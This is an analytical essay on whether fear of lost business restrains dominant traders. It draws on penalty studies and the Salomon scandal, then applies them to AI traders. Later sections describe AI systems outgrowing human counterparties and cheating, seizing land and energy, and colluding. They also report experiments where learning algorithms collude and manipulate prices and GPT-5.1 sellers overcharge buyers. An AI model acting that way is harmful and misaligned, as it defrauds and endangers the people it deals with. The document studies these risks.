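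Even when customers were the victims, the companies kept most of their business. A 2.31% fall in value is equivalent to losing 2.31% of future profit. In the worked example, the bond-trading system lost all of its $10 million annual income when the funds left, a loss worth $190 million today. If it lost only 2.31% of that income, the loss would be worth $4.4 million. A specialist trader could lose a much larger share than the British companies, most of which were large banks and insurers in which one division had misbehaved. But the example's assumption that every customer leaves is clearly extreme.

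Larger companies also lost a smaller share of their value. Armour and colleagues estimate that a company ten times as large as another loses about 0.9 percentage points less. They suggest that investors already know more about large companies, so they learn less from the announcement. Another possible explanation is that customers find large companies harder to replace, as the pessimists would expect. The data cannot separate the two explanations, and the effect of size disappears in some versions of the analysis.

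### What a fall in the share price may really measure

The reputational loss is what remains after subtracting the payments, so it includes anything else that worried investors. For example, they may have expected the company to lose the profits it used to make by cheating. Armour and colleagues tested this by comparing offences that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with others that had not, such as poor protection of customers' data. They found no significant difference in reputational loss between the two groups.

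Investors may also expect more fines. *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* (Agarwal and Muckley, 2022) studied 69 British penalties on financial firms between 2009 and 2019. The firms' shares fell by 1.58% on average, similar to the earlier result. The paper reports that firms lost $8 of reputation for each dollar of fines, but its own averages (a reputational loss of 1.01% and payments of 0.57%) imply less than $2. The ratio also depends heavily on a single fine, equal to 23% of one firm's value, which accounts for more than half of the average fine.

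A more serious difficulty is that shares also fell at competitors that had done nothing wrong. The most closely matched competitors' shares fell by 1.03%, compared with 1.37% for the punished firms they matched. If customers were leaving the punished firms, these competitors should have gained business and their shares should have risen. Agarwal and Muckley think investors concluded that regulators might punish the competitors next. The same fear could explain part of the fall at the punished firms, in which case the fall overstates how much business they lost.

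Studies that find large losses are also more likely to be published. In *Financial Crime and Punishment*, de Batz and Kočenda (2023) combined 111 studies of how share prices react to news of financial crime, covering 17 countries. The average published fall was 1.8% a day, but it shrank to 0.5% after they corrected for this bias. Over the full period around the announcement, the correction reduced the average fall from 4.8% to 2.1%. The British average of 1.68% was already below 2.1%, so it does not look inflated. The correction applies to the total fall in share prices and does not test whether the victim's identity matters.

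Brož (2024), in *The impact of announcements of regulatory and law enforcement penalties*, examined nearly 600 penalties against American banks between 2000 and 2022. The banks' shares rose on the day a penalty was announced, though they fell some days later. Investors may have already known about the investigation and feared a larger penalty, so the rise does not mean that they approved of the misconduct.

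The other study, *Impact on The Firm Value of Financial Institutions from Penalties*, covers 308 actions over money laundering and economic sanctions from 2000 to 2018. Banks that had to pay a civil penalty were worth less in the following quarter. This is some evidence that harming third parties can be expensive, but the penalty itself lowers a bank's value, so the result does not show that customers left.

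### Companies that misreported their accounts

The largest estimates of lost reputation are for companies that deceived their investors. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected all 585 American enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with enough data lost 38% of their market value on average, counting only the days when important news came out.

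Some of that value had never been real. Suppose a company overstates its assets by $10 million, and companies in its industry are usually worth 1.5 times their recorded assets. Correcting the accounts would lower its value by $15 million even if nobody minded the deception. Karpoff and his co-authors estimated this correction from the largest amount each company wrote off during the case, then subtracted it, along with fines and legal settlements, from the total loss.

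When the truth came out, a company lost every dollar by which it had inflated its value, plus another $3.08 for each of those dollars. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the extra loss and damage to its reputation for $2.71, more than seven times as much.

"Reputation" here includes managers' time, the cost of new financial controls and higher interest on loans, as well as lost sales. If investors also decided that the company's prospects were worse than they had thought, that would count too. On the other hand, Karpoff and colleagues could not measure losses after a company's shares stopped trading, and about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock market before their cases ended.

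These companies had deceived the people whose money they needed. A trader that depends on outside investors has a similar reason to keep honest accounts, regardless of how it treats strangers on an exchange. That reason is weaker for a trader that finances itself from its own profits.

### Salomon Brothers in 1991

The best example for those who think reputation restrains dominant traders is Salomon Brothers, which lost clients and funding within days of admitting that it had cheated in the market for American government debt. Treasury rules prohibited any firm from bidding for more than 35% of a new issue. Paul Mozer, the head of Salomon's government bond desk, evaded the limit by submitting bids in customers' names without their permission. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Salomon and a few customers got 94% of the notes available to competitive bidders in one auction in May 1991,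 or $10.6 billion of $11.3 billion.

On 9 August Salomon admitted to false bids in three auctions. Five days later it added that its top three executives had known for months and had not told the authorities. The next day it confirmed that several large clients might reduce their business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clients May Leave Salomon Because of Wrongdoings*.

John Macfarlane, Salomon's treasurer at the time, describes what followed in *The Salomon Brothers Treasury Auction Scandal*. The California public employees' pension fund, the bond manager PIMCO and the World Bank publicly stopped dealing with Salomon. The British Treasury dropped it from a sale of shares in British Telecommunications. Lenders were a more urgent problem, because Salomon paid for most of its bonds with short-term loans secured on those bonds. Some lenders stopped making even these loans, though they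 could hardly lose money on them, and others demanded higher interest and more security. Salomon also had $11.6 billion of unsecured debt due by the end of the year. It sold assets to raise cash, reducing its total from $150 billion in mid-August to $97 billion by the end of September.

It is hard to say how much of this damage came from the threat of official exclusion. Clients and lenders began to leave before the authorities imposed any penalty, which suggests that private discipline worked without official action. But they could guess that a severe penalty was coming, and a lender has good reason to avoid a firm the government may soon close. Macfarlane recalls that nobody would have renewed the unsecured debt if prosecutors had charged the firm.

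On Sunday 18 August he told the board that Salomon might survive a ban from Treasury auctions, but would not survive losing its status as a primary dealer, one of the firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve. The three executives resigned, and the investor Warren Buffett, whose company had $700 million in Salomon, took over as chairman. The government then withdrew its harshest penalty, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Punishes Salomon, Rescinds Harsh Penalty* reported. Salomon could still bid for itself in the auctions, but not for customers.

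By January 1992 most of Salomon's secured lenders had returned on normal terms, four months before the firm settled with the authorities for $290 million. TIME noted that it escaped criminal charges. According to Macfarlane, the clients who had stayed were mostly those who had dealt with Salomon for years and knew its staff well. A long record of good dealing can therefore discourage a firm from cheating and also soften the punishment if it does cheat. Euromoney's *Citigroup* later judged that Salomon never seemed able to recover from the scandal, but a firm's later fortunes depend on much besides its reputation.

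Salomon was dominant in only one relevant sense. It could control the supply of a government note, but it could not do without its lenders for more than a few weeks. It had also misused its customers' names and deceived the government, which sold it bonds and decided whether it could trade. The governments that dropped Citigroup after 2004 had similar power over that bank.

### How large a penalty has to be

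Cheating loses a trader money on average if the penalty for being caught is greater than G/q, where G is the gain from cheating and q is the chance of being caught. The penalty includes fines, compensation and the value today of all the business the trader loses. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain.

In *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) worked out what individual executives gained and lost from misconduct. One was the chief financial officer of OCZ Technology, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission charged with accounting fraud.

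| Gains during the misconduct | | Losses after its discovery | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance pay | $100,000 | Fall in the value of his shares | $7,089,827 |
| Profit from trading shares and options | $722,716 | Lost earnings | $403,767 |
| Rise in the value of his shares | $3,770,171 | Fines and repayments | $130,000 |
| **Total** | **$4.59 million** | **Total** | **$7.62 million** |

By these figures he ended up about $3 million worse off. The paper gives $3.55 million, but the items it lists do not add up to that. Before discovery, the misconduct would have lost him money on average only if the chance of being caught was above 60%. At a 25% chance, his losses if caught would have had to exceed $18 million for the same to be true. Almost all of the deterrent came from the shares he owned. The official penalty was less than 2% of his total losses and far smaller than his gain, so on its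 own it could not have deterred him even if discovery had been certain.

Other executives had less at stake. Amiram and colleagues found that 25.9% of those they studied came out ahead even though their misconduct was discovered. These executives usually owned fewer shares, and only 7% of them lost their jobs at the time. If the chance of discovery is 25%, more than half of the sample could have expected to gain. The calculation leaves out shame, and the study excluded executives under criminal investigation. Still, a penalty large enough to deter a company may not deter the people who decide how it behaves.

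The companies in the study by Karpoff and colleagues lost $4.08 for each dollar of inflated value when they were discovered, including the dollar itself. If the inflated dollar counts as the gain, cheating becomes unprofitable when the chance of discovery reaches about 25%. Nobody knows the true chance. Karpoff and his co-authors very roughly estimated it at 40% to 80% by comparing enforcement actions with the number of companies that corrected their accounts. De Batz and Kočenda cite a later estimate that American authorities catch and punish only 3.5% of misreporting. At that rate, the penalty would have to be almost 29 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable.

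How large a penalty the authorities must impose depends on whether the victims are clients or strangers. Suppose the owner of the bond-trading system is worth $1 billion, gains $5 million by cheating and has a one in ten chance of being caught. The total penalty has to exceed $50 million to deter the cheating. If the victims are clients, the British average suggests that lost reputation will cost the owner about $23 million, which leaves $27 million for the authorities to impose. If the victims are strangers, the authorities may have to impose all $50 million, or 5% of the owner's value. The average British fine in those cases was 0.19% of the firm's value, or $1.9 million for this owner.

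In *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a VoxEU column about their study, Armour and his co-authors argued that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties. They noted that banks had since paid far larger sums for rigging interest-rate benchmarks and currency markets. Better detection would also help, because raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 30% would reduce the necessary penalty from $50 million to about $17 million. That is still almost nine times the fine that the British average implies.

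## Whether an AI that outgrows its counterparties still has reason to deal fairly

Salomon Brothers gave way in 1991 because it needed its lenders the following week and expected to need them for years afterwards. A fast-growing AI trader may instead depend on its present counterparties for a while and then hardly at all, and both sides may see the change coming. The inequality assumes the same L in every later period, so it can make such a trader look safer than it is.

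### A trader that doubles every year

Suppose the bond-trading system starts with $100 million of its own and earns $10 million a year from honest trade with the funds. Investments elsewhere double its wealth every year, but its profit from the funds stays the same. It can cheat once by pushing up the closing price and selling its bonds to the funds at that price. It would gain 5% of its wealth at the time, but all the funds would then leave for good. With a δ of 0.95, their future business is worth $190 million to the system.

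| Year | Wealth ($ million) | Gain from cheating ($ million) | Value of future business ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 190 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 190 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 80 | 190 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 160 | 190 |
| 7 | 6,400 | 320 | 190 |
| 8 | 12,800 | 640 | 190 |

Cheating becomes profitable in year 7. If the funds detected and punished it only one time in ten, it would become profitable in year 3. Stronger punishment doesn't help for long, because even if the funds' business were worth ten times as much, the system would outgrow it by year 10.

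A patient system might not cheat in year 7. Cheating a year later would gain it $640 million, which is worth $608 million in year 7, so the system does better to stay honest while its wealth keeps doubling. It has most reason to cheat when its growth slows. Until then, the funds can learn very little about its intentions from its clean record.

Now suppose everyone can see that the growth will stop in year 10. The system will cheat that year if the funds still deal with it, so they leave before year 10 starts. Year 9 becomes the last year of trade, so the system would cheat then, and the same reasoning rules out trade in every earlier year, as in any game with a known last round. This happens even though the system never leaves the market and could gain only $5 million by cheating in year 1. The system also loses, since nine years of honest trade would have been worth about $74 million to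 it.

### When nobody knows the date

Cooperation can survive if the date when the system stops needing the funds is uncertain, because a constant chance of reaching that date has the same effect as a lower δ. If the chance is one in ten each year, the funds' future business is worth $59 million to the system instead of $190 million, and the system still has reason to be honest if it would gain less than $59 million by cheating. If the chance is one in two, that limit falls to $9 million.

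The funds must also be willing to take the risk. Suppose a fund gains $100,000 in a year of honest trade and loses $500,000 in a year when the system cheats it. If the chance of being cheated that year is one in ten, the fund's expected gain is $90,000 and its expected loss is $50,000, so it should keep trading. It should leave once the chance rises above one in six.

This is a problem if the system keeps growing, because the risk probably rises each year. If everyone expects it to pass one in six in year 8, the funds will leave in year 8 however well the system has behaved. Year 7 is then a known last round, and cooperation unravels as before. An uncertain end helps sustain cooperation only if the funds are also unsure when the risk will become too great.

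As in the chain-store game, counterparties' doubt about the system's character can also delay its cheating for years, but the system still has reason to cheat at the end.

### A cheat that can finance itself

A trader can also use the proceeds of cheating to make itself independent. Economists studied this problem in lending to governments, which creditors can seldom force to repay. In the 1980s many thought that poor countries repaid foreign loans so that they could borrow again. In *Sovereign Debt* (a 1988 working paper, published in a journal in 1989), Bulow and Rogoff proved that under fairly general conditions this motive cannot support any lending.

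Suppose the bond-trading system borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, at 5% interest, and its debt never exceeds $100 million. At the start of a good year it owes the full $100 million and is supposed to pay $5 million in interest and repay $50 million of the debt. In the bad year that follows, it would borrow $50 million again and pay $2.5 million in interest, leaving it $47.5 million to spend.

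Instead it defaults, keeps the $5 million, and puts the $50 million into government bills that also pay 5%. In the bad year the bills are worth $52.5 million, so it can spend the same $47.5 million and have $5 million left over. It is $5 million better off in each year than if it had repaid, and it can repeat the cycle forever without borrowing again. Lenders who foresee this will not let the debt reach $100 million. The same argument applies to any lower limit, so they will not lend at all.

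The theorem requires that lenders compete, that the borrower can save money where its creditors cannot seize it, and that whoever holds the savings can be relied on to return them. It also requires that the borrower can buy assets that pay out in roughly the circumstances in which it would have borrowed. Creditors who can seize the borrower's assets or obstruct its trade can lend up to the value of that threat, but a good repayment record does not increase that amount. Bulow and Rogoff left open what happens when the borrower knows important things that lenders don't.

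Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, challenged the assumption that a country can default and then save safely abroad. A country that deposits money abroad relies on a foreign bank, and on the courts behind it, to pay the money back. If nobody can make binding promises, the defaulter has nowhere safe to put its money. Kletzer and Wright showed that lending can then survive through a rule of cheating any cheater. If a new lender helps a defaulter, the old lenders offer the defaulter terms that induce it to cheat the new lender, which deters new lenders from helping. The defaulter can end its punishment by making a large enough payment to the lender it cheated.

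History does not settle the dispute. In a review also called *Sovereign Debt*, Aguiar and Amador (2013) report that most countries able to borrow abroad have defaulted at least once, and that repeated default is normal. In one large sample, settling a default took eight years on average, and investors typically lost 30% to 40%. Defaulting countries therefore face a long interruption in borrowing, but creditors' legal claims could cause it as easily as lost trust.

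The theorem concerns borrowing and insurance, which savings can replace, so a trader can still have other reasons to be honest. Savings in government bills, for example, would not replace the system's $10 million margin on the funds' bonds. But lenders brought down the Hunts and frightened Salomon, and a trader that has taken enough to finance itself no longer has to fear them. Its victims would have to reach its savings instead, through a court or the bank that holds its assets.

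### Promises from a party that will be stronger later

The funds may also have reason to act against a growing trader before it has done anything wrong, because a party that expects to be stronger later cannot credibly promise to hold back once it is. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) used this idea to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off, and Robert Powell (2006) showed that rapid shifts in power cause the same problem in many kinds of conflict.

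Suppose two sides share an income of $100 million a year for ten years. If they fight, they permanently destroy a fifth of it and the winner takes the rest. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $400 million to each side. Both would do better by sharing the income peacefully.

But suppose one side is rising, and from next year it would win nine fights out of ten. The weaker side could then expect only $8 million a year from a fight, and the rising side would have no reason to give it more. Even if the rising side handed over the entire $100 million this year, the weaker side would end up with only $172 million by waiting, so it does better to fight now. A promise of $45 million a year would leave both sides better off than a fight, but the rising side would gain by breaking it next year.

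If the weaker side's chance of winning fell by only five percentage points a year, waiting a year could be worth up to $424 million to it, and a large enough payment would keep the peace. Peace therefore depends heavily on how fast that chance falls.

In a bond market, funds could fight a growing AI trader by moving business to rival dealers while those dealers still exist, or by pressing for tight position limits. They might do the same to an honest system that grows very fast. That system could reassure the funds by growing more slowly, or by placing assets under someone else's control while the funds are still strong enough to insist on it.

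### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar argument about humanity as a whole in their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems that can plan for the long term and have goals of their own. Under present law, such a system owns nothing, cannot enforce a contract, and can expect its owner to shut it down or change its goals, so threatening it with further punishment achieves little. Salib and Goldstein propose giving it the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that it would have something to lose.

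In one model, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 5,000, and if both sides attack, each gets 1,000. Each ordinary trade earns each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have gained by attacking.

The calculation is generous to peaceful trade because it leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein suggest would only increase the number of trades required. But if next year's dollar is worth 95 cents and the two sides trade once a week, all their future trades together are worth only about 3,040, which falls short of the 5,000 however long peaceful trade lasts. With one trade a day, they are worth about 21,300, so the argument works much better when trade is frequent.

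The model also fixes an attacker's total earnings at 5,000, no matter when it attacks. An AI that attacked after 1,667 trades would therefore lose everything it had earned from them. If it could keep those earnings, it would compare the 5,000 only with the trades still to come. In the paper's three-round example, trade earns 4 a round and a successful attack brings the attacker's total to 10, so trading in all three rounds earns more, at 12. But an AI that kept its 8 from the first two rounds and attacked in the third would have 18, and cooperation would unravel. Trade also makes both sides richer, so there may be more to seize later.

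Salib and Goldstein think trade can overcome the problem of shifting power, because it creates new wealth instead of moving wealth from one side to the other. In the ten-year example, suppose peaceful trade adds $50 million a year, and the weaker side can always claim half of that by threatening to stop trading. Waiting is then worth up to $447 million to the weaker side, more than the $400 million it could expect from fighting. But this works only if the stronger side still wants what the weaker side sells.

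They accept that an AI could become so powerful that it had little to fear from conflict and little to gain from trade, though they think it would have to be extremely powerful. To stop weaker systems from using their new rights to reach that point, they would forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight and require them to disclose how they used their computing power. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves freely. These limits matter as much as the rights do, because without them the rights could help an AI grow until it no longer needed to trade.

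There is some evidence that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Israelis and Palestinians could expect to live beside each other indefinitely, which is the condition most in doubt when an AI outgrows its counterparties.

### What the weaker side could still sell

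An AI that is better than people at every task could still gain by hiring them because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

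An AI can copy itself, so it may run short of computer chips rather than time. People don't need chips to live, so an AI could pay them to maintain its buildings and use its chips for more valuable work. But if electricity is scarce, people compete with the AI for it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the AI might then prefer to take the world's energy and let people starve.

Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned a popular argument that a very powerful AI would not trade with people because people don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or chasing away other insects. By her rough estimate, a million ants would work for about $5 of sugar a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. People could not force ants to do this work. People don't trade for it because they can't tell ants what they want or what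 they would give in return, and ants may be unable to remember a deal. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply to them.

Grace concedes that the comparison with ants is less reassuring in another way, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. She argues that people could still offer to get out of the way. But an AI would pay them to leave only if that cost less than removing them itself, just as a householder would pay ants to leave only if that cost less than poison.

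Comparative advantage shows that an AI can gain more by trading with others than by doing without them, but not that it gains more by trading than by taking what they have. Suppose a worker's help is worth $50 a day to an AI, but the land and electricity the worker uses would be worth $200 a day. The two can still agree on a wage that benefits both. But the AI would gain $150 a day by taking the land and electricity and losing the worker's help, unless taking them cost more than that.

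Pension funds do badly by this standard because they own many bonds but have few skills that an AI trader would need.

In an online discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited comparative advantage and the shift in spending towards work that is hard to automate. For example, as factories and farms became more productive in the twentieth century, their share of the economy shrank. These effects could keep human incomes high for a long time, but they may not keep an AI honest. In the doubling example, the funds' business never shrank, but the amount the system could gain by cheating grew to exceed what that business was worth to it.

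### Whether other AI systems would protect human property

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, offers a reason for restraint that does not depend on human labour. If some AI systems seized human property, every other AI would have to wonder whether it was next. Investment and trade would suffer, which would hurt the thieves too. Assadi compares this to Alaska, which the other 49 American states could easily plunder. They don't, mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards.

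L in the inequality would then be a cheating AI's business with other AI systems, which could remain large after its business with people had become trivial. This is a version of the third position, with AI systems in place of the merchant guild. It would give a pension fund some protection even if no trader needed the fund's business.

Assadi lists several cases where the protection would fail. A single AI that surpassed everyone else would have no peers to worry about. A group of AI systems might coordinate so well that its members did not fear each other. Or AI systems might settle on a rule that protects only their own property. Assadi thinks the danger is greatest if a powerful society of AI systems meets human society suddenly, as British settlers met the people of Tasmania in the nineteenth century. If many different systems develop gradually and work inside organisations that people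 also own, the line between the two groups is harder to draw.

Medieval trade gives some reason to worry that an AI trader could cheat humans while dealing fairly with other AIs, because merchants had little reason to join a boycott when a ruler mistreated only another group. A pension fund would be safer if it held bonds and shares of the same companies that AI systems had invested in, because a trader could not then rob the fund without also robbing some of its own peers.

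## What AI traders do in repeated markets

The theory so far assumes that traders understand what they stand to lose, but an AI system may not behave as if it does. Researchers have begun to test this with AI traders in simulated markets. Simple learning algorithms restrained each other through the threat of retaliation, but this protected their joint profits at everyone else's expense. Language models acting as buyers could have punished sellers who cheated by taking their business elsewhere, but mostly did not.

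### Learning to go easy on rivals

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) took a standard model of a financial market and replaced the speculators with learning algorithms. The speculators know what the asset is worth and trade repeatedly in a market with two other groups: noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who ignore news about that value. A market maker, also an algorithm, sets the price.

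Speculators who compete in such a market reduce each other's profit. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every share they buy raises the price by $1 for both. If each buys 2.5 shares, the price rises by $5 and each makes $12.50. Either could make $14.06 by buying 3.75 shares while the other still bought 2.5. If they compete, each buys 3.33 shares and makes $11.11.

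This is another repeated prisoner's dilemma. G is $1.56 and L is $1.39, so if each speculator always knows what the other did, holding back is worthwhile when δ is at least 0.53.

The algorithms learned to trade through Q-learning, without being taught a strategy. In Q-learning, a program keeps a table estimating how profitable each action is in each situation. After every trade, it moves the relevant estimate a little towards the latest result. At first it often tries actions at random, and later it mostly picks the one with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues deliberately kept their speculators simple, with no way to communicate and a memory of only one period.

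The speculators still learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's later summary of this research, explains that why they held back depended on the amount of noise trading.

When there was little noise, prices revealed how much the speculators had traded. If one of them traded too much, the price moved past a certain level and the others traded aggressively in response, which cut everyone's profit. The algorithms had learned behavior similar to the price wars in Green and Porter's theory.

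When there was a lot of noise, prices revealed too little for traders to police each other, and Dou and colleagues proved that this was true even for perfectly rational speculators. The algorithms held back anyway, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose bold trading earns $10 on average and cautious trading earns $8, but noise makes the result of a bold trade $40 higher or lower. If the algorithm's estimates start out correct and each new result gets a weight of one tenth, one unlucky bold trade lowers the estimate for bold trading to $6. The algorithm then switches to cautious trading and stops collecting the evidence that would correct its mistake. A lucky trade raises the estimate to $14, but the algorithm keeps trading boldly, so later results correct the error.

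Goldstein calls these two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, neither kept profits up.

The low-noise result is good evidence that future dealings can restrain an AI trader, but this restraint does little to help the trader's customers. In the example above, holding back raises the speculators' combined profit from $22.22 to $25, and the people who sold them the shares lose the difference. The price also moves only halfway to the share's true value instead of two thirds of the way. Dou and colleagues likewise found that collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. As in Carlin and colleagues' truce between dealers, the restraint protected only traders who could retaliate.

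Collusion was also stronger when the speculators were more patient or there were fewer of them. Patience left outsiders worse off here, though optimists count on it to make a large trader behave well.

The good behaviour in the high-noise result should be interpreted with caution, because the algorithms' gentle trading didn't depend on having anything to lose later. They might trade less gently if their owner installed a better learning method.

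Dou and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept. Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm does not react to being in a laboratory. But a learned strategy also depends on the market where the algorithm learned it. Real markets contain many more kinds of trader than these experiments, and their rules change.

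### Algorithms that plan ahead

In a second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), the same three economists used a more advanced kind of Q-learning, which lets an algorithm predict how events will unfold. They also added trend followers to the market.

According to Goldstein, the planning algorithms learned to manipulate the price together, but the simpler algorithms did not. When the asset's true value rose, the planning algorithms bought until the price exceeded it, then gradually sold as the price fell back. They profited at the expense of the trend followers, and the market became more volatile.

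A scheme like this needs cooperation among the manipulators, because each could gain by selling just before the others. Goldstein reports that something similar to the price-triggered punishments sustained this cooperation, though the full mechanism was more complicated. Repeated dealing therefore did not prevent manipulation, and it seems to have supplied the discipline that made joint manipulation possible.

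The algorithms never exchanged a message, so an investigator looking for an agreement between them would find no evidence of one. This adds to the legal problem of intent that already arises when a single system learns to spoof.

The profit depended on trend followers who were repeatedly fooled by the same pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence that algorithms can learn to coordinate than that they could keep profiting from coordination.

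### A learner that nobody can punish

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a single algorithm trading against a fixed rule for how its orders move the price. The algorithm has 21 steps to buy and sell and must end with no holdings, so it can profit only by moving the price.

In the earlier examples, buying and selling the same number of shares moved the price equally far, whether or not the trader split up the orders. Here, large orders move the price less per share than small ones. An order 20 times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. If buying one share raises the price by 1 cent, buying 20 shares one at a time raises it by 20 cents, while selling all 20 in a single order lowers it by only 1.35 cents. A trader can profit by buying slowly and selling everything at once, if the extra cost of trading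 quickly isn't too high.

The algorithm learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. After it had practiced for 500 rounds, the researchers tested it 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility, which is how much the price moves by itself.

| Volatility | Learner's average profit (in units of 0.0001) | Chance of a result this strong if the true average were zero |
|---|---|---|
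| 0.0168 | 11 | 40% |
| 0.0030 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.0020 | 5 | 0.1% |

A comparison program started with the correct form of the price rule but had to estimate the numbers in it from 500 past orders. It lost money on average at all three levels. A trader may therefore be able to find a manipulative strategy by trial and error without understanding why it works.

This is weaker evidence about real markets. The highest volatility in the table is the realistic one. Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the movements of Microsoft's shares, and at that level the profit could easily have been luck. The price rule is also extreme. Other researchers often assume that an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so an order 20 times as large moves the price about 4.5 times as far. With that rule and everything else unchanged, the paper's formula implies that the best profit from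 20 equal purchases and one sale would be about 98% smaller.

The learner's reward also contributed to this result, because it favoured buying at every step. When the researchers reversed its sign, the learner learned to sell first and buy back at the end.

Nobody in this experiment can refuse to trade with the algorithm or report it, so q is zero. The study therefore gives evidence about G, the gain from cheating, but not about whether the prospect of future business would have restrained the algorithm.

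### When both sides want a high price

Manipulation can also arise without a victim on the other side of the trade. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) analysed a market with two traders. The market maker decides how strongly each trade moves the price, and the market taker decides how much to buy or sell. Each tries to increase the market value of its cash and shares.

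Suppose the maker owns 400 shares and the taker owns 600. A $1 price rise makes the maker $400 richer on paper and the taker $600 richer. They compete over the terms of each trade, but both benefit if the price rises above what the shares are worth.

Foscari and colleagues proved that a broad class of simple learning methods leads two AI traders to overprice persistently, without either needing to threaten the other. The result holds even if both traders look only one period ahead, so it does not depend on future dealings.

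The shared interest disappears if the traders' holdings add up to zero, as they do in a futures market, where every bet on a rise has a matching bet on a fall. The theorem is therefore more worrying for shares and bonds than for the contracts that Coscia and Sarao spoofed.

The extra wealth exists only at market prices. To sell a large holding, either trader would need a buyer willing to overpay, as the Hunts did with their silver. The model has no outside buyers and no lenders demanding repayment. It could still describe a fund whose managers earn fees on the market value of its assets, because they would profit from overpricing without having to sell.

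The paper also simulates 50 runs of 1,000 days each, with traders that follow fixed strategies and do not learn. The simulation illustrates how overpricing grows once the traders behave in a certain way, but the evidence that they would learn to behave that way is mathematical.

### Language models as buyers and sellers

Language models also tended to collude without an agreement in two earlier studies cited in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). The paper's own experiment is closer to a pension fund's position because it tests whether customers can keep a better-informed seller honest.

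In each simulated market, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays four sellers and four buyers. The sellers offer a service whose quality buyers cannot judge, as with much medical or financial advice. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller $2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets $1.60.

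Sellers post their prices first. In the basic version, they can then provide either treatment and charge for either one. A dishonest seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one.

Erlei and Meub first ran 50 single-round markets under each set of conditions. Sellers given no particular instructions, or told to maximise their own earnings, always planned to cheat in this way, and no buyers entered the market. When sellers were liable for solving the buyer's problem, every buyer entered. Sellers still overcharged, but buyers got the treatment they needed.

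The researchers then ran 15 markets for each condition, each lasting 16 rounds, without the liability rule. In half of the conditions, sellers kept the same labels throughout, so buyers could remember who had treated them badly. In the others, the labels changed every round. Buyers never saw how a seller had treated anyone else.

When trading was repeated, most buyers came back, mainly because sellers cut their prices. But sellers became hardly any more honest, as this comparison with an earlier experiment on people shows.

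| Sellers | Big problems undertreated, sellers not identifiable | Big problems undertreated, sellers identifiable | Buyers per active seller, sellers identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own earnings | 100% | 100% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise joint earnings | 6% | 3% | 3.1 |

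In this experiment, the seller's instructions mattered far more than its reputation. A buyer whose problem remained unsolved knew that a seller had undertreated it and, if the sellers' labels stayed the same, which seller had done so. But q also depends on whether buyers respond to cheating, and these buyers seldom did. They chose sellers mostly by price.

Punishment could have worked if the buyers had used it. At a flat price of $6, honest treatment would give the buyer $4 a round and the seller an average of $2. Undertreating one big problem saves the seller $4, so losing that buyer for three rounds would leave the seller worse off. Instead, the buyers who faced identifiable, self-interested sellers paid about $4.11 for a treatment that worked only half the time. Over the 16 rounds, they earned less than they would have by staying out of the market.

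Erlei and Meub also report that these buyers earned $55 per market when they could identify sellers and $160 when they could not. Reputation probably explains little of this difference, because the sellers undertreated every big problem in both cases and charged similar prices. The buyers who could not identify sellers were luckier, since the paper's averages imply that about 69% of those treated had small problems, compared with 48% of those who could.

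The experiment is not a fair test of the optimists' position, because all the agents knew that round 16 was the last. In theory, self-interested sellers who know this should cheat from the start. Reputation might restrain sellers more in a market with no fixed end, but only if buyers are willing to leave a seller that cheats them.

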